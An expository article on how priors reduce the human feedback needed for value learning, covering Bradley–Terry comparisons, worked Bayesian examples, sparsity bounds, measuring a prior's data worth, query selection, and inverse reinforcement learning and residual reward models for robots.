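# Sample Efficiency of Value Learning Under Structured and Uninformative Priors

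## How a prior can save feedback, and how the saving is measured

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can learn what people want when nobody can write it down in advance. A programmer can state the goal of a chess program in one line, but the goal of a program that plans someone's journeys depends on the traveller, and few travellers could state it exactly. The program has to learn the goal from evidence provided by people, whose time is expensive and whose answers vary from day to day.

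Suppose a program books trains. Most trips offer a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one, and to choose between them the program needs to know how much money an hour of travelling time is worth to the traveller. It can ask the traveller questions, offer two trains and record which one the traveller takes, or look through old bookings. Any such signal is called feedback, whether it is a demonstration, a choice or a comparison. A program that starts with no idea of what an hour is worth needs a lot of feedback before it can book well. One that starts from a guess, say that most people value an hour at about twenty dollars, may need only a few answers. But the guess will be far off for some travellers, and their first answers will go towards correcting it. In simple cases researchers can calculate exactly how much feedback the guess saves or adds, but in harder cases they have to measure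 it, and the measurements can mislead.

### Rewards, comparisons and priors

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much somebody wants it. For the train program, the reward of a trip could be minus the fare in tens of dollars, minus w times the hours, where w is the traveller's weight on time. If w = 2, the traveller values an hour at twenty dollars. A reward model is a reward function that a system has learned from feedback, and in current systems it is usually a neural network.

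Much of the feedback in this field consists of pairwise comparisons, that is, single judgments that option A is better than option B. A comparison contains no numbers, so getting from comparisons to rewards takes an assumption about how people answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two options have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

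If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences, relies on this formula. Developers first train a language model on answers that people wrote, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers get a high reward.

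In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the program doesn't ask the traveller anything, but infers from past bookings which reward function would explain them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that one popular version of IRL assumes the same kind of choice model as learning from comparisons, and much of the same mathematics therefore applies to both.

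A prior is what the learner assumes about preferences before it sees the feedback in question. In the Bayesian form it is a probability distribution, for instance a bell curve for w centred on 2. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the feedback to give the posterior, which is the learner's belief afterwards. An uninformative prior favours no particular preferences; the usual example is a very wide bell curve centred on zero. A structured prior builds in some assumption about the preferences.

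### What a prior can build in

The simplest structured prior specifies a likely value, such as an hour being worth twenty dollars, give or take five. Other structured priors describe the form of people's preferences more than their content.

One such assumption is that preferences have fewer dimensions than the options do. A train journey has dozens of attributes, but perhaps travellers differ mainly in thrift, haste and how much they mind discomfort. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. It assumes that each user's rewards for possible answers are a weighted mixture of a few basis reward functions shared by all users. Once the system has learned these functions from earlier users, it needs a new user's feedback only to estimate that user's weights.

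A different assumption is sparsity, which means that only a few of many attributes matter, though the learner does not know beforehand which ones. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of someone who chooses a smartphone by price, camera and interface and ignores where it was made.

A prior can also encode correlations between preferences. A traveller who hates changing trains probably hates tight connections too, so an answer about one gives some information about the other. Aouali's thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), uses correlations in recommendation systems that choose among a great many items. Its model relates the items through a smaller set of shared effects, such as product categories. The reward lost while learning then grows with an effective number of items, which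 can be far smaller than the actual number. This guarantee is an average over problems drawn from the prior, so it applies when the prior is right.

Hierarchical models assume that people are similar. They treat each person's preferences as a draw from a group distribution, which the learner estimates from many people. The twenty dollars is then the average for earlier travellers rather than somebody's hunch, and the five dollars is how much those travellers varied. The shared basis of Bose and colleagues combines this structure with fewer dimensions, because the basis comes from other users' comparisons.

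The last kind of prior comes from weights pretrained on other data. A reward model for a chatbot normally starts as a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text. Its starting weights favour some reward functions over others, although nobody wrote these assumptions down as a probability distribution and nobody can read them off the weights. The only way to measure how much feedback this prior saves is to train with it and without it.

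### No learner starts from nothing

An uninformative prior still makes assumptions. *Being an informed Bayesian* (Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, 2014) calls a truly non-informative prior impossible to construct, and the train example shows why. If the value of an hour is equally likely to be anything between ten and a hundred dollars, the chance that it exceeds fifty dollars is 56%. The same travellers can also be described by how many minutes they would spend to save one dollar, which runs from 0.6 to 6. If all values in that range are equally likely, the chance that an hour is worth more than fifty dollars drops to 11%. Both priors are flat, but the probabilities differ by a factor of five because a prior that is flat on one scale is uneven on the other, and the problem gives no reason to treat either scale as the natural one.

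When feedback consists of comparisons, a wide prior can build in a strong assumption about how people choose. Suppose the prior for the difference in reward between two options is a normal distribution centered at zero with standard deviation 10. About three quarters of this distribution lies beyond a difference of 3 in one direction or the other, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the same option more than 95% of the time. A learner with this "uninformative" prior therefore starts by assuming that people strongly favor one option in most comparisons.

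Even a program with no explicit prior makes assumptions of this sort. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) keep a user's estimated weights small by penalising their squared size, a routine way to stabilise training. This is mathematically equivalent to using a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The choice of attributes, the decision to add them up, and the Bradley–Terry formula are assumptions too. The formula is a model of behaviour, and a wrong behavioural model can produce errors that no amount of data corrects. The sensible comparison is therefore always between one set of assumptions and another. Reimherr and colleagues first choose a baseline prior, the one a practitioner would adopt without any real prior information, and measure every other prior against it.

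### A prior worth sixteen answers

The simplest case that can be worked out in full has one unknown, the weight w. We can keep the algebra short by treating each answer as a direct but noisy reading of w (the traveller names the extra fare they would pay to save an hour). The noise has variance 4, so a typical answer is off by about twenty dollars. The prior is a bell curve with centre m and variance 0.25, which is a spread of five dollars.

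Without the prior, the best estimate after n answers is their average, and its expected squared error is 4/n. With the prior, the estimate is the posterior mean. Bayes' rule weights each piece of evidence by one over its variance, so that an answer gets weight 1/4 and the prior gets 1/0.25 = 4. The prior counts as much as 4/0.25 = 16 answers, all of which happened to say m:

estimate = (16 × m + n × average answer) / (n + 16)

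Suppose first that the prior is right on average, meaning that travellers' true weights scatter around m with variance 0.25. The expected squared error is then 4/(n + 16), the same as n + 16 answers would give without a prior. Reducing the error to 0.1, a typical miss of about three dollars, takes 40 answers without the prior and 24 with it.

For any one traveller, though, the true weight sits at some fixed distance b from the prior's centre. Two things then go wrong with the estimate. The answers are noisy, which contributes 4n/(n + 16)², and the prior pulls the estimate towards the wrong place, which contributes (16b)²/(n + 16)². Together:

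expected squared error = (4n + 256b²) / (n + 16)²

| Answers | No prior | Prior right on average | Centre off by 1 | Centre off by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.680 | 2.600 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 1.833 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 1.063 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.133 | 0.378 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.106 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

With b = 1, an error of ten dollars, the prior helps only below 8 answers. The two methods tie at 8, and after that the program would do better without its prior. Reaching 0.1 takes 53 answers instead of 40. With b = 2, the prior helps only for the first answer, and reaching 0.1 takes 104. All the columns eventually converge, so the harm is temporary, but someone who answers only ten questions will stop long before then.

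In general, the break-even point is n = 8/(2b² − 1). When b is below about 0.71, there is no such point and the prior helps at every sample size, even though its centre may be off by as much as 1.4 times the spread it claims. So a prior need not be very accurate to be useful. But even when the prior is exactly right about the population and saves feedback on average, about 16% of travellers lie further than 0.71 from its centre. After enough answers, the program would have served each of them better with no prior.

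A wider prior reduces this risk. With variance 1 instead of 0.25, the prior is worth 4 answers instead of 16. For a traveller at b = 0.5, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 33 answers with the wide prior and 24 with the narrow one. At b = 1 the wide prior needs 36, still fewer than the 40 needed without any prior. At b = 2 it needs 46, while the narrow prior needs 104. For anyone who doubts the centre of the prior, saving 58 answers at b = 2 is worth the 9 extra at b = 0.5. The wide prior also keeps most of the benefit in the first few answers, when a prior helps most. For the traveller at b = 0.5, the expected squared error after 4 answers is 0.31 with the wide prior, 0.20 with the narrow one and 1.00 with none.

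### Fewer unknowns

Real preferences involve more than one number. The reason to expect savings there comes from a result about linear rewards, where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the learner has to find the d weights. Zhu and colleagues analysed the standard estimate, the weights that make the recorded comparisons most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error after n comparisons is at most a constant times

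√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Error here means the typical mistake in estimating the difference in reward between the two options in a comparison. The squared error is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of free parameters and n is the number of comparisons. Yao and colleagues give the same d/n as the minimax rate for the general case, which is the best rate any method can guarantee in the worst case. Doubling the number of parameters therefore roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed to reach the same error, as does halving the squared error with the number of parameters fixed.

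The constant in the bound depends on how far apart rewards can lie. It contains a factor of about 5 when no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, and about 150 when rewards can reach 5. Both are worst-case figures, but a comparison does give almost no information when one option is much better than the other, because everybody gives the same answer. The bound also applies only to pairs like those in the data, and low error on those pairs does not guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which a system that picks the option with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, for any number of comparisons above one. A cautious version, which marks down options with little data, has a loss that shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

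If the error depends on the number of unknowns, then an assumption that removes unknowns should save feedback, and sparsity is the case with the sharpest theory. Yao and colleagues prove that when only k of the d weights differ from zero, the minimax rate drops from d/n to

k log(d/k) / n

For a buyer who cares about 3 attributes out of 1,000, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 17. Both rates leave out constants, so the actual saving may differ from this ratio. The logarithm reflects the feedback needed to find out which attributes matter. There are about 166 million ways to pick 3 attributes from 1,000, and a comparison yields at most one bit of information, so identifying the right three with certainty would take at least 28 answers, not counting any needed to learn how much each attribute matters.

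The estimator that attains this rate has to try every set of k features, which is infeasible when d is large. In practice, one penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and does not require knowing k. Yao and colleagues show that this faster method achieves a rate of k log(d)/n, nearly the best possible, provided the compared pairs let the learner tell the features apart. Without that condition, their guarantee weakens to the square root of this rate, and halving the error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

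Their experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. On simulated preferences with 100 features, the penalised method was more accurate than the ordinary one, and the advantage was largest with few comparisons and few relevant features. They also tried it on human comparisons of chatbot answers, training only the last layer of a small language model, which has 2,048 features. The penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3% at every sample size. It kept about 4.5% of the weights after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200, or roughly 90 and 150 features. Part of this growth occurred because they relaxed the penalty as the data grew, but it is also consistent with many features mattering slightly, with no clear line between relevant and irrelevant ones. When they trained the whole network, the gain shrank to 0.9%.

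Removing unknowns saves feedback in a different way from guessing their values. The prior in the train example replaced 16 answers whether the target was a rough estimate or a precise one, so it saves a smaller fraction of the answers as the target gets more precise. Cutting 50 unknown weights to 5 divides the number of comparisons needed by ten at every level of accuracy, so the absolute saving grows with precision. The risks also differ. Enough data will correct a bad guess about a value, but a learner that has ruled out a dimension cannot learn preferences along it, however much data it gets. Shenfeld and colleagues faced this trade-off when they chose how many base reward functions to allow, with 40 answers from each user. Adding functions improved predictions up to about six, but helped little after that.

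Pretraining seems to work more like removing unknowns than like guessing a value. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) compared language models pretrained on a large body of text with models of the same size trained from scratch, and asked how much data the latter would need to reach the same loss. When fine-tuning data were scarce, pretraining in effect multiplied them. The models learned to predict text, not preferences, so the result is a reason to look for a similar multiplier in reward models but doesn't prove that one exists.

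### Reading a learning curve sideways

Outside toy examples, nobody can compute that a prior is worth 16 answers. Researchers have to run the learner with and without the prior and plot accuracy against amount of feedback for each. People usually read such a plot vertically, noting how many points more accurate the structured learner is at, say, 100 comparisons. It is more useful to read the plot horizontally, by choosing a level of accuracy and subtracting the amount of feedback the learner needs to reach it with the prior from the amount it needs without. The difference is the data worth of the prior, which is the extra feedback a learner without the prior needs to reach the same accuracy.

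Statisticians have long used a version of this quantity, called effective sample size. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review of how trials use earlier data, gives the easiest case. If the unknown is the probability of a yes, and the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the prior counts as a + b observations. For less convenient distributions, according to the review, different methods of calculation can give different values, so a report of the number has to include the method.

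Most of these formulas depend only on the prior and the statistical model, not on the data, so they cannot be used to detect a wrong prior. Reimherr and colleagues' method can, because it matches the two learning curves at each sample size and gives a negative worth where the prior hurts. In one of their simulations, a prior with a nominal worth of 4 observations was worth 4 when its centre was one standard deviation from the truth. It was worth about 6 when centred exactly on the truth, because real earlier data would never have landed there so precisely. When its centre was four standard deviations away, it cancelled about 9 of 20 observations. The size of this loss depends heavily on how error is defined. Their measure adds the learner's remaining uncertainty to the squared error, and by squared error alone the loss would be 13 observations.

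For the train program with b = 1, counting squared error only, the prior's data worth starts at 4 answers, reaches zero once 8 answers have been collected, and keeps falling towards −32. It never recovers, but after a thousand answers the misplaced prior wastes only about thirty of them, or 3%, which has little effect on accuracy. Whether an advantage or a handicap lasts as data grow can therefore depend on whether it is measured in feedback or in accuracy.

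Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, devised a way to measure the horizontal distance between real, jagged learning curves. They adapted the same pretrained language model to classification tasks in two ways, either putting a generic classifier on top or phrasing the task as a text with a gap for the model to fill. They trained both versions on amounts of data ranging from 10 examples to the full data set, four times at each size, for 1,892 runs in all. Then they measured the area between the two curves within the band of accuracies that both reach, and divided it by the height of the band to get the average horizontal distance in data points. The phrasing was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On a test of word meanings it was worth −424, meaning that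 the version with the phrasing needed more examples on average than the one with the classifier.

They also ran a control to find where the advantage came from, replacing meaningful answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so that the model had to learn from the data what each name stood for. On MNLI nearly all of the advantage remained, so it came almost entirely from the wording around the gap rather than the meaning of the answer words. They also found that on large data sets the phrasing was still worth a similar number of examples but improved accuracy less, much as the formula for the train program would predict.

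Horizontal reading breaks down when one of the curves is flat. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their personal reward models with a single reward model for everybody. The common model does not learn from the new user's answers, so no number of answers would bring it level with the personal one, and the number of answers the personal structure is worth has no finite value against this baseline. The comparison does make sense against a separate model for each user, which improves with data. Le Scao and Rush had a milder form of this problem on one task, where the generic classifier never did better than guessing the most common answer. A statement of data worth therefore needs to include the baseline, the target accuracy and the measure of error.

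### Better questions are a separate saving

A learner can also save feedback by asking better questions, and this saving does not depend on how good its prior is. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning (2022)*, a survey, distinguishes ordinary learning curves, which describe how many randomly drawn examples are necessary, from active learning, or query selection, which is about choosing the examples to ask for. The ordinary curve does not apply when the learner picks its own examples, because they are no longer a random sample.

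Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the options on the attribute in question, where p is the chance that the traveller prefers A. At even odds p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at 95 to 5 it is 0.0475. For the same difference between the options, a question that the traveller finds hard to decide therefore gives about as much information as five easy ones, and this gain requires no change to the prior.

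Li and Yan give an example in which an existing method chooses its comparisons badly. There are three possible answers, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The method looks for answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a reference answer, but then draws both members of each comparison from that uncertain group. When the reference is the good answer, the method can keep comparing the two poor answers with each other. These comparisons reduce uncertainty about the difference between the two poor answers, but not about the difference between either of them and the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Their remedy compares an answer from the current version of the system with one from the previous version and updates the reference accordingly, which avoids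 the exponential delay.

If an experiment gives the structured learner well-chosen questions and the uninformed learner random ones, the difference between their curves combines the saving from the prior with the saving from the questions. Changing one thing at a time separates the two. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for the choice of questions. With the low-dimensional structure fixed, their learner needed 15 answers to well-chosen questions to match what random questions achieved with more than 40, a factor of 2.7. They also report that their method needs about 25 times less data than a separate model for each user. The two factors should not be multiplied, because the 25 is for the method as a whole, and both come from simulated users played by language models. The way of fitting the model should also be held fixed, because it can save feedback even when the prior and the questions stay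 the same. Zhu and colleagues show that when people rank several answers at once, fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently in the long run than splitting it into pairs, the approach used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The two savings also interact. A good prior can improve query selection, because a learner needs some idea of which pairs are near even odds before it can ask about them. A good prior can also reduce how much selection adds. *Random Is Hard to Beat (2026)* reports that active selection gave little or no benefit over random sampling in online direct preference optimisation, a method which trains a language model on fresh comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper attributes this partly to the strong priors that the models bring from pretraining, and partly to the richness of the answers available for comparison. It tested one selection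 strategy, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. By contrast, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning (2026)* reports that its selection algorithms consistently beat existing ones, both in the accuracy of the reward model and in picking the best of several answers. The studies measured different things, and a reward model can become more accurate without making the final language model noticeably better. Testing whether a strong prior replaces good questions would require running all four combinations, with and without the prior and with and without selection, on the same people and the same target.

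## Robots that start from other tasks or from a rough reward

A person can teach a robot to lay a table by doing it in front of the robot. This gives the robot more information than a yes or no, because every movement is a choice among several that the person could have made. But a household robot needs a reward for every arrangement of plates, hands and furniture that its camera might show, whereas the train program needed only one number. Five or ten demonstrations cannot determine all those rewards, so much depends on what the robot's designers build in beforehand.

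### A formula with room for a prior

The Bayesian form of IRL goes back to a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir. It applies Bayes' rule to whole reward functions:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function and D is the set of demonstrations. P(R) is the prior, P(D | R) is the probability that a person with reward function R would have given these demonstrations, and P(R | D) is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The middle term requires a behavioural model, and the usual choice is the softmax:

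P(D | R) = product over all (s, a) in D of [ exp(c × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c × Q(s, b)) ]

Each pair (s, a) consists of a state s, such as the position of the robot's hand and the plates, and the action a that the person took there. Q(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible under R. The sum runs over every action b available in that state. The number c measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At c = 0 the person acts at random, and as c grows the person becomes nearly certain to pick the best action. With only two actions, the softmax is again the Bradley–Terry model, with c times the difference in Q replacing the difference in reward.

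The formula does not specify P(R), and many later papers made it uniform. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) did this in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but noted that other priors could include knowledge of the domain or the demonstrator. In one of their examples, a person puts a vase in the centre of a table. The vase may belong in the centre, or it may belong anywhere on the table. The demonstration fits both explanations, and a uniform prior does not favour either.

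Brown and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by choosing which questions the robot asks. For each state, their robot calculates a near-worst-case estimate of the reward it would lose by acting on its current best guess. It then asks the person what to do in the state where this estimate is highest. On simulated 8×8 grids with 48 features, this worked better than asking about the states where the robot was least sure which action to take. Because the prior stayed flat, the improvement came entirely from the choice of questions.

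### Borrowing from other tasks

A robot that has already watched people do other chores has some evidence about what people tend to reward. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a hierarchical model to put that evidence into P(R). The model groups tasks instead of people, and demonstrations of every task update the learner's beliefs about the distribution that the reward functions come from. The same mathematics covers several experts who perform one task with different preferences, because it requires only that each demonstration has its own reward function.

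They built two versions. One keeps the softmax and gives each demonstrator a separate c. It also defines a reward function as a total of 1 divided among the states. Without a fixed total, doubling every reward and halving c would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged, so one could not tell from the data whether a demonstrator had a strong preference or was just careful.

The other version replaces the softmax, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf considered awkward and hard to justify, with a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. The learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy, the rule by which the person picks actions. For each tolerance ε, it then admits the reward functions under which that policy falls less than ε short of optimal, and it weights the tolerances by their prior probability. An engineer may well find it easier to say how far an expert is likely to fall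 short than to choose a value for c.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf ran their tests on small simulated problems. With ten demonstrations in total, the first version's advantage over imitating the demonstrator grew as the number of tasks rose from one to ten. In another experiment, with one 50-step demonstration per task, the hierarchical model lost less reward than a model that assumed one reward function for all demonstrations, and the gap widened with more tasks. The single-reward model slowly got worse because each new task added data that contradicted its assumption. The rewards in this experiment were drawn from a hierarchical model of the kind being fitted, so the prior was guaranteed to have the right form.

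### Learning where to start

With camera images, the reward function is a neural network with many thousands of weights, and nobody can write down a sensible distribution over them by hand. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) instead learns the network's starting weights from other tasks. The paper models the demonstrator as choosing a whole path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. Training on one task adjusts the weights until the places a good planner would visit under the learned reward match the places the demonstrator visited. With only a handful of demonstrations, a large network overfits by memorising the demonstrated path, and the learned reward is no use when the furniture moves.

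To find starting weights θ that avoid this, their method repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training tasks and take a few demonstrations of each.
2. For each task, start from θ and take one or a few gradient steps on those demonstrations. One step gives adapted weights φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and α is the step size.
3. Measure how well φ explains other demonstrations of the same task.
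4. Change θ so that the results of step 3 improve across the batch.

For a new task, the learner starts from θ and takes up to 20 gradient steps on the new demonstrations. The weights θ are chosen to do well after a little adjustment, whereas ordinary pretraining optimizes for weights that already do well on the average training task. These two sets of weights can be very different.

A few gradient steps cannot move the weights far from θ, so θ acts like the centre of a prior. For a simple enough model, stopping early is exactly equivalent to using a bell-shaped prior centred on θ, whose width depends on the size and number of the steps. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation for deep networks.

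Their first test was a navigation game seen from above. Each task uses three of a hundred figures from the video game StarCraft, one as the goal and two as obstacles, on a map of grass and dirt tiles. The penalty is 8 for crossing an obstacle, 2 for a grass tile and 1 for a dirt tile. The learner sees only pixels and demonstrated paths. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,000 such tasks and tested on 32 others. They judged each learned reward on a new map with the same objects in different places, so memorising a path did not help.

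The learned starting weights did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while the other methods overfitted until they had at least ten. Training from random weights was the best of the other methods, and it matched the learned weights at about 20 demonstrations. Ordinary pretraining on all the tasks did worse than starting from random weights, and pretraining on a single task made little difference. The learned weights also kept their advantage on figures that had never appeared in training.

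The second test took place in simulated houses seen through the robot's eyes. In some tasks the robot had to reach an object or a room, and in others it had to pick something up and carry it elsewhere. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks and gave five demonstrations of each new one. These are the percentages of new tasks that the robot completed:

| Method | Carry, known house | Navigate, known house | Carry, new house | Navigate, new house |
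|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL after ordinary pretraining | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| IRL from random weights | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| IRL from learned starting weights | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| Learned starting weights, no demonstrations yet | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

The gain is 8 to 10 points on the harder carrying tasks and 1 to 3 points on navigation, where there was little room to improve. Training from random weights is a strong baseline here because the learner sees every view in the house, more than 2,000 images on average, which is often enough to learn useful visual features. The starting weights help the learner get more from five demonstrations, but the last row shows that they are of little use without any.

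Producing the starting weights also takes feedback. In the navigation game, each training task needs at least two demonstrations, one for step 1 and one for step 3, so 1,000 tasks need at least 2,000. The weights save fewer than 20 demonstrations on each new task, so they reduce the total number needed only after more than 100 new tasks. Xu and colleagues did not have to collect demonstrations from people, because a planner that knew the true reward produced them. A company with thousands of old recordings would not have to collect them either, but a laboratory that did would do better to train from scratch unless it expected a long series of similar tasks.

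### How few demonstrations could be enough

All these learners used whatever demonstrations they were given. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) asked how many demonstrations a learner would need if a teacher who knew the reward function chose them as well as possible. Because infinitely many reward functions explain any given behaviour, Brown and Niekum required the learner only to find one that leads to the same behaviour as the teacher's.

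Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w. If the teacher takes action a where b was possible, the learner can conclude that

w · (μ(a) − μ(b)) ≥ 0

where μ(a) lists how much of each feature the teacher can expect to meet after taking a, with later encounters discounted. Geometrically, each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. The optimal policy as a whole corresponds to a certain set of cuts, many of them redundant. The teacher's job is to cover the cuts that matter with as few demonstrations as possible, and Brown and Niekum's algorithm does this greedily, always picking the demonstration that adds the most cuts still missing.

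In a grid of six cells, one of them grey, how much a learner can infer from a demonstration depends on where it starts. From one cell, the best route happens to avoid the grey cell, so a learner who sees it cannot rule out that grey and white cells are equally bad. From the top right corner, the best route detours around the grey cell, and this one demonstration narrows down the weights as far as the complete policy would.

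On random grids of 81 cells with eight features, the algorithm needed about 17 state–action pairs on average. A learner trained on these pairs chose a wrong action in fewer than 1% of states. An older method of choosing demonstrations stopped after five to eight pairs, and its learner chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states, so the extra ten or so pairs were necessary.

The figure of seventeen is more a benchmark than a practical method, because the teacher has to know the optimal policy and never make a mistake. It is useful for showing how much query selection could still improve. On 100 slightly larger grids, Brown and Niekum compared the benchmark with three ways for the learner to choose its own questions. Asking wherever the learner was least sure of the best action ended up no better than asking at random. The near-worst-case rule of Brown and colleagues came close to the benchmark.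 So in small problems of this kind, a learner that already asks good questions can gain little from better ones, and any further reduction in data has to come from the prior or the behavioural model.

Standard Bayesian IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts well, but a good teacher also picks instructive examples. Brown and Niekum changed the behavioural model to reflect this, adding a term to the likelihood that favours reward functions under which the demonstrations would have been a good choice for teaching. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, their learner needed fewer demonstrations than the standard one when their algorithm had picked the demonstrations to be informative. Those demonstrations fitted the learner's assumption perfectly, which would not be true of demonstrations from a person who had given no thought to teaching.

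### A rough reward with a learned correction

Many people who could not steer a robot arm through a task can still say which of two attempts looks better. These comparisons are easy to give, but robots trained on them commonly use thousands. An engineer can often write a rough reward in a minute, though. For pushing an object to a target, it might be the negative sum of the distance from hand to object and the distance from object to target.

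Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a rough reward and learn only a correction to it:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The rough reward r₀ stays fixed. The correction r′ is a small neural network that takes the value of r₀ as one of its inputs, and they use the Bradley–Terry model to fit it to comparisons. They derive the method from a bell-shaped prior centred on r₀, which would penalise large corrections but let enough data override the penalty. But in the implementation, they replace the penalty with a hard limit that keeps r′ between −1 and 1. No number of comparisons could correct a rough reward that was wrong by much more than that, so they scale down any rough reward that varies too widely.

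They tested three sources for r₀: a formula written by hand, code that GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task, and a reward inferred by IRL from demonstrations. The baseline was PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. In nearly all the experiments, the answers came from a scripted teacher, a program that uses the true reward.

The usual budget for the simulated robot arm is 5,000 comparisons, requested 50 at a time. Cao and colleagues cut this to 500 by requesting 5 at a time, and to 1,250 by requesting 50 at a time but only a quarter as often. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% in both cases. With the handwritten formula or the GPT-5 code as r₀, the success rate stayed at 85% or higher. The method can therefore work with a tenth of the usual feedback, but we don't know how many comparisons the prior saves, because Cao and colleagues did not count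 how many PEBBLE needs to reach the same 85%.

In a smaller experiment, five human volunteers gave 400 comparisons for a task in which the robot opens a window. The version with a rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The screen displayed each clip's true total reward as a hint for close cases, so the answers were not purely human judgments. But when a clip with a high score looked clumsy, most of the volunteers preferred the other one.

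The rough reward also helped the robot learn despite wrong answers. When the scripted teacher answered wrongly 10% of the time, a baseline called MRN succeeded in pressing a button in 16% of attempts without the handwritten reward formula and 99% with it. When 15% of answers were wrong, it succeeded in 2% of attempts without the formula and 46% with it.

Cao and colleagues also made the rough reward worse on purpose:

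- **Incomplete.** With only part of the formula, such as the distance from hand to object, the robot still reached 100% success at unlocking a door or pressing a button. Training on rough rewards alone, without comparisons, never got beyond 60%.
- **Empty.** With r₀ set to zero, the robot at first learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which starts with a phase of free exploration that the new method leaves out.
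- **Random.** Random numbers in place of r₀ did not stop the robot from learning.
- **Reversed.** With the sign of the formula flipped, so that it rewarded moving away from the target, the robot still reached 100% at pressing a button. At unlocking a door it learned more slowly than PEBBLE, so there the prior cost more than it saved.

Reversing the formula had only a mild effect because the reversed formula still identifies the distances that matter. Since r′ receives the formula's value as an input, the correction only has to learn that low values are good. A more plausible formula can be harder to correct. For a walking robot, GPT-5 wrote a reward that added up speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still received half the maximum reward. The correction had to cancel this reward for standing still before the robot could learn to walk, and learning was slower than with a handwritten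 reward for staying upright.

How the learner used the prior also mattered. When Cao and colleagues used the reward inferred from demonstrations as starting weights and fine-tuned it on comparisons, button-pressing stalled at 20% success. It reached 100% when they kept the same reward fixed and learned a correction to it. In the fine-tuned network, the gradient dropped almost to zero when training switched from demonstrations to comparisons, so the network stopped changing. Like Xu and colleagues' result with ordinary pretraining, this suggests that starting weights are a reliable prior only if the training that produced them prepared them for adjustment.

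### When a vision-language model supplies the reward

Even a rough reward formula requires knowing the positions of the object and the target. A vision-language model can compute a reward from the camera image instead. It is trained on captioned images to convert pictures and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) called embeddings, which point in similar directions when the picture and sentence match. The reward can then be the similarity between the embeddings of the current image and a sentence describing the goal, such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart".

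Such rewards are noisy. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAFT, a method that reduces the noise using assumptions about the task. One is symmetry. A pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as good as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so a picture and its mirror image should get the same reward, while an upside-down picture should get a different one. The other is smoothness, meaning that the reward should change in proportion to the change in the robot's situation. While the robot practises, SAFT adjusts about 0.2% of the model's weights to fit one of these assumptions, without human feedback.

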